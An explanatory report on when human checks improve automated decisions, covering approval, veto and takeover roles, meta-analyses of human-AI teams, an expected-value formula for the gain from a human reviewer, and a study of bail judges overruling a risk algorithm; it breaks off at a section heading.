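# When Human Involvement Improves Automated Decisions: The Features That Predict It

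## What counts as human involvement, and what it is compared with

Many automated systems let a person approve, stop, correct or take over what the machine does. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer's report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The US National Park Service's short history *Stanislav Petrov* credits him with preventing a mistaken nuclear attack. In 2018 and 2019 the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners could not overcome a flight-control function that wrongly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed.

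In all three events, the machine was wrong and someone was in a position to act. A person can also do damage by overruling a machine that was right. People debating where to keep a human check usually cite features of the decision: whether the situation is new, how much time there is, how often the automation errs, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and whether the answer depends on values. Those features are hard to assess without knowing what the person does and what the result is compared with.

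### Four forms of involvement

Human roles are usually described by their position relative to a "loop". *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives typical definitions. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a supervisor receives updates and gives guidance. With the human out of the loop, the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions.

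Some of the confusion around the phrase "human in the loop" comes from its origins in different fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. *Humanwashing* (2026) fairly objects that describing someone as in, on or next to the loop tells a reader little about what is happening. It is more informative to ask what the person can do and what happens if they do nothing.

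Approval before the action is the strictest arrangement. *Trustworthy agents*, a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gives the example of a user who lets the software read a calendar freely but requires it to get approval before sending anyone an invitation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate. A gate can't guarantee that the person thinks before approving, and Baum and Laux say that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is not an overseer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic argues for replacing approval prompts in its own coding tool with an automated check. It reports that users approve 97% of the prompts, and that paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while the automated check caught 89%.

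When a person monitors a system and can veto its actions, the system acts unless she intervenes, rather than waiting for her approval. A warehouse supervisor, for example, watches a fleet of robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong, but the robots carry on if she looks away. Baum and Laux call this a switch, and place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind at this point, although the scale presents the change as one more increment. There is a practical reason to agree, because an approver who fails to respond halts the process, while a monitor who fails to respond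 lets every error through. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

Taking over after a failure is more demanding than vetoing, because the person has to do the task as well as stop the machine. A familiar example is a driver who has to take the wheel when the lane markings disappear and the car can no longer steer itself. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that a person who must correct a machine's work has to be about as capable at the task as the machine, while a person who can only abort it just has to recognise an error.

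The EDPS warns that the handover may also never happen, because a system can run into conditions outside its design without any mechanism for passing control to a person. In 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS attributes the failure to unusual light and obstacles that were rare in the training data. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or trained on and those it now encounters.

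In the remaining form, a person decides with machine advice. For example, a driver picks one of three routes offered by a navigation app, or a judge reads a computed risk score before ruling on parole. The person has formal authority over every case, but the advice may still determine the decision. Automation bias means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

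People do not always follow bad advice, though. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. People also move from one position to another. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users who stop approving each step, let the software run, and interrupt when something seems unusual. So studies of "human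 oversight" may examine quite different activities, and a result about advice may not hold for a veto or a takeover.

### Three comparisons

The claim that human involvement improves decisions is incomplete without a comparison. The combination of person and machine might do better than the person alone, the automation alone, or whichever of the two performs best alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls an improvement over the person alone "human augmentation" and an improvement over both the person alone and the automation alone "synergy".

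The answers can differ widely. Suppose an insurer knows the correct outcomes of 1,000 claims. A clerk working alone gets 700 right, and the software alone gets 900 right. When the clerk sees the software's recommendations and is free to reject them, the clerk gets 850 right.

| The combination (850 right) compared with | Correct alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk alone | 700 | +150 |
| The software alone | 900 | −50 |
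| The better of the two | 900 | −50 |

The software's vendor can truthfully advertise 150 more correct decisions than the clerk makes alone, but the insurer would do better to use the software alone if it cared only about accuracy. One way the combination could get 850 right is if the clerk corrected 30 of the software's 100 mistakes but changed 80 of its 900 correct answers to wrong ones. If the solo scores were swapped, so that the clerk got 900 right and the software 700, the same combination would beat the software by 150 but still fall short of the better performer, now the clerk. The last two rows of the table therefore need separate names, even though they agree in the original example.

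Real experiments produce both patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of tasks that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. The combination outperformed people alone in both tasks, but outperformed the AI alone only in the bird task.

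The right comparison depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital wants to know whether the doctor does better with software than alone. If a process could run unattended, a human check on it should be compared with the automation alone. Someone free to choose any arrangement should compare the human and automation together with whichever of the two does better alone.

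Most published evidence compares human-AI combinations with people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of those results, about one in eleven, included a measurement of the AI alone. On average, combinations outperformed people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.53 (the difference between two average performances in standard deviations) but fell short of the better of the human or the AI working alone by 0.35. Their 2024 analysis, which covered 106 experiments and mostly older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. The two analyses have few studies in common, so their agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat.

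The 2026 analysis is weaker evidence about alarm systems and autopilots because it excluded rule-based decision aids and simple predictive models. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 collection, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the averages describe advice far better than vetoes or emergency takeovers.

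The results also vary widely between experiments. In the 2026 analysis, over 90% of the variation in each comparison reflected differences between studies rather than sampling noise. The average shortfall of 0.35 gives good reason to doubt that adding a person can only help. But because the results vary so much, the average is a poor guide to any particular decision, which is the reason to look for features that predict the result.

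### Reasons that do not rest on better outcomes

People also want humans involved for reasons that an accuracy score does not measure. *Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists several roles for them. The corrective role (fixing errors) and the resilience role (acting as a backstop when the system breaks down) concern outcomes. Others include giving reasons to the people affected, protecting their dignity, and being accountable for the result.

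Accountability is perhaps the most common of these. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) distinguishes a human who can identify and correct misbehaviour from one whose presence assures others that somebody will bear the consequences. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame while a potentially faulty system stays in use. An organisation may value that arrangement even if the person prevents no errors, which is a good reason to consider blame separately from performance.

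A patient who agreed to have a surgeon decide about an operation has not consented to have software decide, however accurate the software is. A society may also want people to retain authority over its technology in the long run, including the practical ability to change or withdraw it, and may accept some extra mistakes today to keep that authority. Chiodo and colleagues call this keeping "social control" over technology.

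These reasons all bear on what may be called a human-retention rule, which requires a person to stay involved in a decision that automation could make alone. The calendar setting that requires approval before an invitation goes out is a small private example, and legal duties of oversight are large public ones. Defenders of such a rule often give several reasons at once, which makes it difficult to say what would count against it. Evidence that the person lowers accuracy would defeat a defence based on accuracy but not one based on consent.

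Only the defence that human involvement improves outcomes is a prediction about results, so it is the one that novelty, time pressure and the other features can support or undermine. It is also the defence that rule-makers most easily get wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which policymakers notice something an algorithm cannot do and add a human to make up for it. That particular human may not be able to supply what is missing with the time and information available.

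### What a predictor has to do

A rule for when to keep a human involved can only use features that somebody can observe before the decision. Nobody could follow the rule "Involve a person whenever the machine is wrong", because it requires knowing about the error in advance. We now know that no missiles were coming when Petrov doubted the computer, but the instructions for his post could not have made that fact the condition for doubting it. Novelty can be observed in advance only some of the time. A driver can see that a road ahead has no markings, but an unusual case that looks ordinary gives no such warning.

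The feature must also distinguish involvement that helps from involvement that harms. High stakes are observable in advance but do not make this distinction, since they were present in the Soviet command centre and in both cockpits. A general measure of how readily people intervene does not make it either. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), people accept incorrect recommendations because the system seems authoritative, and they fail to step in when it meets an unfamiliar case. They also reject correct recommendations because they do not understand them, and interfere with tasks the machine does better. Making people more willing to override will therefore reduce some of these errors and increase others.

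A rule-maker can easily check whether a system explains its output, and it seems plausible that an explained output is easier to judge. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, whether they compared the person and AI together with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. In their 2026 analysis, they found a larger gain over people alone where the AI explained its output. That would matter to a hospital choosing software for its doctors, but it gives no reason to think that a person who reads explanations improves on a system that could run without a person.

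Dividing a task so that people and AI handle different parts was associated with better results on both comparisons in the 2026 analysis, but showed no significant effect in the 2024 one. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory because the features of experiments overlap, so a correlation with one feature may be due to another. Such a correlation is enough to suggest a predictor, but relying on it in a new setting also requires knowing what the feature changes: how often the machine errs, how often the person catches the error, how often the person replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, or how much harm each kind of mistake does.

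## The arithmetic of adding a human check

We can measure the insurance clerk's value by counting the mistakes the clerk corrected and subtracting the correct answers the clerk changed to wrong ones. This measure is fair only if every mistake costs the same and the clerk's time is free, and in practice neither is usually true.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, considered the simpler choice of whether a person or an automated system should detect failures. Their criterion comes from expected-value decision theory. You multiply the harm or benefit of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the best total.

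A detector can miss a real failure, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing has failed. The criterion needs the probability of both mistakes for the person and for the machine. It also needs some facts that are the same whoever does the job, namely the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions and the prior probability of failure (how likely a failure is before anyone looks at the evidence). If each mistake is priced against the right response in the same situation, the sum for either candidate is:

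Expected cost = P(failure) × miss rate × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The candidate with the lower expected cost gets the job. That cost depends partly on the prior probability of failure, so the better choice can change even if neither candidate's skill does. An operator who misses few failures but raises many false alarms may be the better choice for an old machine that often breaks down, and the worse choice for a new one that rarely does.

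A human check adds a person who can overrule the automation. Sheridan and Parasuraman write that their method can also compare different modes of automation, and the two modes here are the automation alone and the automation with a human check. The formula below is derived by the same method but does not come from their paper.

### Adding a person to a machine that already decides

Take an invented hospital pharmacy. Software sets the dose on every prescription, and a pharmacist looks at each one and can change it before the drug goes out. The calculation has six terms:

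- p, the error rate: the share of doses that the software gets wrong before any human check.
- h, the catch rate: the probability that the pharmacist corrects a dose when the software is wrong.
- f, the false override rate: the probability that she overturns a dose when the software is right.
- Ce, the cost of an error that nobody corrects, compared with the same error put right.
- Co, the cost of overturning a right decision.
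- D, the cost of review and delay for each decision.

Without the pharmacist, the expected cost of a prescription is p·Ce. With her, it is p·(1−h)·Ce for the errors she misses, plus (1−p)·f·Co for the right doses she overturns, plus D. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives the value of the check:

**Gain = p·h·Ce − (1−p)·f·Co − D**

Suppose that h is 0.6, f is 0.02 and the review is free. Here is what happens over 10,000 prescriptions, still with invented numbers:

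| | p = 0.05, Ce = Co = 1 | p = 0.005, Ce = Co = 1 | p = 0.005, Ce = 100, Co = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses from the software | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong doses she corrects | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Right doses she overturns | 190 | 199 | 199 |
| Gain per prescription | +0.011 | −0.017 | +0.280 |

When the software's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the pharmacist is as skilled as before, but she has far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct doses to change by mistake. Her review reduced errors at the old rate, but now it raises the share of wrong doses from 0.5% to about 2.2%.

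A false override and a missed error are equally harmful if she replaces the software's dose with her own, since a wrong dose does the same harm whoever chose it. But if an override only holds the prescription until the doctor confirms it, a false override makes the patient wait an hour. If a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as that wait, the check again does more good than harm, even at an error rate of 0.5%.

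With D at zero, the check pays when:

**h/f > [(1−p)/p] · (Co/Ce)**

The left side is how many times likelier the pharmacist is to overturn a wrong dose than a right one, which here is 30. The right side is the number of right doses for every wrong one, multiplied by how serious it is to overturn a right dose relative to missing a wrong one. If the two mistakes are equally serious, the right side is 19 at p = 0.05, so her check helps, and 199 at p = 0.005, so it does more harm than good. She breaks even at an error rate of about 3.2%. If missing a wrong dose is 100 times as serious as overturning a right one, the right side at p = 0.005 falls to about 2, and her check helps.

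### Why the false override rate has to be in the sum

A human check should be judged by its false alarms as well as by how many errors it catches. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that someone who rejects everything will detect every error, so false alarms need to be limited or penalized. A pharmacist who changed all 10,000 doses would catch every error but would also spoil every dose that the software got right.

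Some models leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers correctly classify every case they see, which sets h to 1 and f to 0. This may be a sensible simplification for planning a review team's workload, but it can't help determine whether a check does harm, because a free check by reviewers who never make mistakes can't do harm.

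Researchers can measure both rates when they know the right answers. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined people searching for undersea threats with software that marked possible targets. It defined "misuse" as the share of incorrect marks that people accepted, which is 1 − h, and "disuse" as the share of correct marks that they rejected, which is f. Both measures cover only objects that the software marked. The software also errs when it fails to mark a target, and people's chance of catching that error could be quite different, so a single catch rate may not describe both kinds of error.

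A working pharmacy often won't know which doses were wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI models write and test, recommends planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. It also suggests comparing how often people override the machine with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, or more frequent. If so, the measured catch rate will be too high.

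Suppose a person ignores the machine's answer and decides afresh between two options, and she is right with probability a, whichever option is correct. Then h = a and f = 1 − a, and with equal costs and free review the gain is a − (1 − p), her accuracy minus the machine's, so the check helps only if she is more accurate than the machine. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reaches the same condition for cases that a model hands over to a reviewer. In its environmental case study, the predicted break-even reviewer accuracy was 93.05%, and the measured break-even fell between 90% and 95%. If software is right 99.5% of the time on a two-way decision, a person working this way would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time. She can be less accurate than that and still help if she overrides the machine only when she has strong evidence against its answer.

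Choosing which decisions she checks also helps. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 prescriptions are for children, and these contain 40 of the software's 50 errors. At the same h and f, and if all wrong doses are equally harmful, checking only the children's prescriptions corrects 24 wrong doses and spoils about 19 right ones. This is a small gain, whereas checking everything produced a large loss. A good predictor sorts decisions into groups that differ in p, h, f or the harm from errors, so that people can check only the groups where checking helps.

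### The cost of looking

Manual review can cost too much even when reviewers are perfect. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) considers patients whom a model can classify automatically or send for manual review, and assumes that the review is error-free. Above a certain cost per patient, review is not the best option for any patient. In the gain formula, setting h = 1 and f = 0 leaves p·Ce − D, so a perfect check is worthwhile only when p is greater than D/Ce.

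*Counting the Bandages* (2026) quantified this in an experiment where an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts. The prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average when the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched near the break-even point. At an error rate of 5%, where a full check took 27 minutes and no check lost an expected 30, the model checked every line in 54% of reviews. I hesitate to expect this of people, who rarely have the error rate and the times written out for them, but the break-even point is the same whoever does the reviewing.

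The pharmacist's margin is small by this standard. At p = 0.05, if errors are equally harmful, her review yields a gain of 0.011 per prescription before counting her time. That gain disappears if the burden of reviewing a prescription exceeds about one-ninetieth of the harm of a wrong dose.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a more compact condition, for software that reads fields from financial documents. Review is worthwhile only if the chance that a field is wrong exceeds the chance that it is still wrong after review, plus the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. If the remaining errors include those that the reviewer introduces, this is the gain formula with Ce equal to Co. With this condition, an auditor has to measure only one number for the reviewer, the error rate after review. But that number depends on p, so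 the auditor has to measure it again when the software improves. In the pharmacy, 3.9% of doses are wrong after review when the software errs 5% of the time, and 2.2% when it errs 0.5% of the time.

D isn't fixed either, because time spent on one case delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of AI drafts. If a draft has probability π of containing an error, the probability that the error escapes a review of length r is π·e^(−κr), where κ measures how quickly review finds errors. The catch rate h is therefore 1 − e^(−κr). Each extra minute of review raises h by less than the minute before, while the rest of the queue waits. Reviewing a draft is worthwhile only above some level of risk, and that level rises as waiting becomes more harmful.

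### What each feature changes

Novelty, time pressure and the other features each affect the gain by changing particular terms in the formula.

| Feature | Terms it changes | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | p rises; h may fall and f may rise | Up or down |
| Frequent errors | p rises; h may rise too, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare | Usually up |
| Little time | h falls; f may rise; D rises if waiting is dangerous | Usually down |
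| Reversibility | Ce falls if someone can undo an error later; Co falls if someone can undo an override | Down if only errors are reversible, up if only overrides are |
| Dependence on values | Ce and Co depend on whose priorities count; p, h and f depend on what counts as an error | Unclear until someone settles those questions |
| Independent evidence (information about the case that the person has and the automation did not use) | h rises; f falls | Up |

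A feature can't simply go on a list of reasons to keep a person involved, because it may affect the person as well as the machine. Novelty, for example, makes the machine more likely to be wrong, which raises the value of a check, but it may also confuse the person. Suppose that unusual prescriptions raise the software's error rate from 0.5% to 5% but halve the pharmacist's catch rate to 0.3. If both kinds of error are weighted equally and f is still 0.02, the gain is −0.004, so the check does more harm than good even though the software is wrong ten times as often. At that error rate, she needs a catch rate above 0.38 for the check to help.

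A longer review raises both h and D, so giving the person more time can make the check better at finding errors but worse overall. When both the system's errors and the person's mistaken overrides can be undone, the check prevents less harm but also causes less, so reversibility can raise or lower its value. Anyone who cites one of these features needs to say which term they expect it to change most.

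### Terms that depend on one another

So far the pharmacist's catch rate and false override rate have been fixed, but real people can change both by becoming more or less willing to intervene. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes this with signal detection theory, in which a person acts once the evidence that something is wrong passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises h and f together. The best threshold depends on how common the problem is, what each outcome is worth, and what the automation has reported.

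The pharmacist with h = 0.6 and f = 0.02 did harm at p = 0.005 because she overrode too readily for software that good. Under the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, she could, with no extra skill, raise her threshold for overriding until h is about 0.16 and f is 0.0005. She would then correct about 8 of the 50 wrong doses and spoil about 5 of the 9,950 right ones, a net gain of about 3 doses.

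Apart from the time she spends, a person with an ideal threshold can never do worse than the automation alone, because she can always leave its decision in place. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which suggests that people often don't use the ideal threshold. Finding it requires knowing p, which the person often doesn't know.

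The machine also has a threshold, which designers usually set to give the machine's own best balance of detections and false alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, treats the automated monitor and the person as detectors whose information partly overlaps, and finds that this setting is not the best one once a person is acting on the alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers make safety alarms very sensitive because a missed danger is so harmful, and most of the alarms turn out to be false. Operators come to trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or less often. An operator who ignores a true alarm overturns a right decision, so the designer's caution about misses raises f.

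The terms can even change during a single decision. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) analysed an engine-failure alert that goes off as an aircraft accelerates for take-off. The standard rule is to stop below a critical speed called V1 and otherwise continue. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice and understand the alert, decide whether to stop, and, if so, begin stopping. In Inagaki's model, the alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation, and wrong or late decisions cause losses. By comparing expected losses, he proved that the pilot should have the final say far below V1, and that the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, it depends on the situation. Using an average catch rate for pilots over the whole take-off would therefore give the wrong answer either far below V1 or close to it.

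*Modeling Logical Interdependencies* assigns a 24% chance of human error to an emergency task that requires several agencies to coordinate advice under time pressure, far above its 0.1% threshold for a notable risk of human error. The 24% is an input to a model, not an observed failure rate, but a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that error rates measured in calm conditions will hold in an emergency.

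Multiplying p, h and Ce is correct only if the errors the person catches would do about as much harm, on average, as the ones she misses. If the pharmacist is good at spotting harmless slips but bad at spotting lethal ones, her catch rate will look respectable, but the formula will overstate the value of her checks.

### Rare disasters

Inagaki quotes Sheridan's complaint that the old lists of what people and machines do best require context-specific data, which are mostly unavailable. The gain formula has the same problem, and it is severe for disasters.

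Some uncertainty about review costs or the harm from mistakes need not change the decision. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) varies its cost figures rather than treating them as market prices, and solves for the review cost at which the preferred arrangement changes. The pharmacy can similarly solve for how much worse one kind of mistake must be than the other for the check to break even. At p = 0.005, with free review, that happens when a wrong dose is 6.6 times as bad as a false override. A hospital that is sure the true ratio is between 20 and 500 can keep the pharmacist without agreeing on an exact figure.

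That doesn't work when the range of plausible values includes the break-even point. For example, a machine's catastrophic errors might happen between once in a million and once in ten million decisions, and each might do between 100,000 and a million times as much harm as a false override. With h still at 0.6, the benefit of the check is between 0.006 and 0.6 per decision, while the harm from false overrides is about 0.02. The check could therefore be clearly worthwhile or clearly not, and ordinary operation won't realistically produce enough catastrophes to narrow the range.

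Expected value also may not be the right standard here. Over 10,000 prescriptions, gains and losses can even out, so the average describes fairly well what the hospital will get. But a catastrophe may happen once and leave nobody able to benefit from the average. The calculation for a single decision also ignores option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value. A well-known alternative in decision theory is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is unhelpful for deciding whether to add a human check. If the worst outcome is an uncorrected error, it can happen with or without the person, since she might miss the error. With her, the hospital has also paid for her time, so a hospital following minimax would remove her however good she was.

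Limiting the probability of the worst outcome is more promising. Suppose the hospital will accept at most 30 uncorrected wrong doses in 10,000, and an override only holds a prescription for confirmation. The software alone produces 50, and the pharmacist brings this down to 20, so the hospital needs her even if her salary makes the expected-value sum negative. The weakness is that holding every prescription would also satisfy the limit. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* instead fixes the false-alarm rate and calculates how many errors a checker can then detect. If ignoring a true warning could be as disastrous as acting on a false one, a rule-maker will want to limit both missed errors and false alarms. A checker may be unable to meet both limits just by intervening more or less readily, in which case she would need better evidence.

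## Relative skill and independent evidence

A checker may judge the same facts more skilfully than the machine, or she may have facts that the machine never used. Either advantage should both raise the catch rate and lower the false override rate, so in the gain formula this looks like the most promising feature. But extra information can also mislead a checker, and it seems to have misled most of the judges in one large study of bail decisions.

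### Who does better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) also used 370 effect sizes from the 106 experiments to test which features of an experiment were associated with how well people and AI performed together. The clearest predictor was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by an average of 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71).

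The bird photographs and hotel reviews described earlier show the same split. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its error rate can't explain why people helped in one and hurt in the other. Out of every 100 bird photographs, the AI got 27 wrong alone and 10 wrong when combined with people. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes, a catch rate of at least 63%. Out of every 100 hotel reviews, they introduced four more mistakes than they corrected.

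People who are better than a machine can be expected to improve on it, but in the bird task the combination also beat people working alone. To do that, people had to recognise many of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments did not assign skill at random, and tasks where people beat the AI may also differ in other ways.

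The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better performer by 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes the interval was wide (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, although the gain for creating was not. Approving or vetoing an automated decision is a choice between options, so the better result for creative work offers little support for a human check.

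These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and the AI they used is now old. Whether people or AI do better alone on a task can change over time. If software improves at reading X-rays and doctors don't, the task can move from the group where combinations gained to the group where they lost. The same researchers' 2026 analysis of generative AI found a larger average shortfall than their 2024 analysis. Better AI may be part of the reason, but the two analyses also cover different tasks and systems.

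### Whether people had a chance to learn

The same experiments also allow a more hopeful reading. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and recorded what participants could learn during the experiments. In a typical study, participants attended one session, got no practice, made about 30 decisions and never found out which were right. They could hardly be expected to know when the AI was unreliable.

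Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 on average, and without it they fell short by 0.17. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence is weak. The evidence was stronger where the AI also explained its output, with a gain of 0.30 when participants received feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they did not. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI's answer was correct.

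None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the gain for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes, so it needs further testing. It also matters what people learn. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had decision-by-decision data, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This improves the combination's performance because people override the AI less, but an organisation that already has the software gains nothing by paying a checker who has learned not to override it.

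### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Feedback is often missing from real decisions. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have turned up in court, and neither do researchers who want to assess the judge.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem. It studies 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Under the law, the judges had the narrow task of releasing most defendants while limiting misconduct, which meant missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and they overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations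 to detain.

A lenient judge will release many people the algorithm would detain because she accepts more risk, so those disagreements can't be used to measure how well she predicts. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

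Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, whose behaviour on release was therefore unknown. To estimate it, the researchers used the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so that different judges saw similar defendants. The method works like this:

1. Choose a risk score and consider only defendants at or below it.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants she released against the rate of misconduct among those she released.
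3. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The height of the line there estimates the misconduct if every judge had released everyone in the group.
4. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The judges did worse than the algorithm by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which raised misconduct by about 15%. After allowing for sampling error, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate. About 69% did worse than if the same share of defendants had been released at random. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the defendants the judges detained were on average less risky than those they released.

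These results depend on the extended line. Without it, the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, so the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But at the lower risk scores, at least one judge usually released everyone, so the line did not have to extend far. If it extends only as far as the most lenient judge, and the remaining defendants are assumed to have all behaved well or all behaved badly, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

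If a reviewer overrides at random, a recommendation is as likely to be overridden when it is right as when it is wrong, so h equals f. By the condition in the previous section, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the overrides help only when the machine is wrong more than half the time.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The better judges overrode it about as often as the worse ones, and for similar defendants. Years of experience, party, gender, race and a law degree didn't predict which judges were in the better group. The only background that did was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

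The better judges seem to have differed from the worse ones in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Every judge received a report that described the charges in detail and might mention that the defendant was homeless or that an officer saw signs of mental illness. To test whether this information helped, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the facts available to the first algorithm. The better judges outperformed this imitation of them, so whatever they added to those facts was useful. The worse judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that the extra information misled them.

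The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors noted in the report. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk, with no detectable improvement in results. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges stressed mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Angelova and colleagues call this behavioural evidence suggestive, which is fair because the study did not assign judges to think in different ways.

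The problem also occurs outside courts. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires. In another study they cite, when doctors departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat, they mostly did so without measurable justification. In a third, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

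*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, describes a judge as working with the recorded facts that the algorithm uses, some unrecorded facts that predict behaviour, and noise. A gang tattoo might be informative, while a defendant's manner in court or the judge's tiredness is mostly noise. Giving a judge a longer look at the defendant gives her more of both the useful unrecorded facts and the noise. The review finds only limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

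### Hotline staff with the wrong scores

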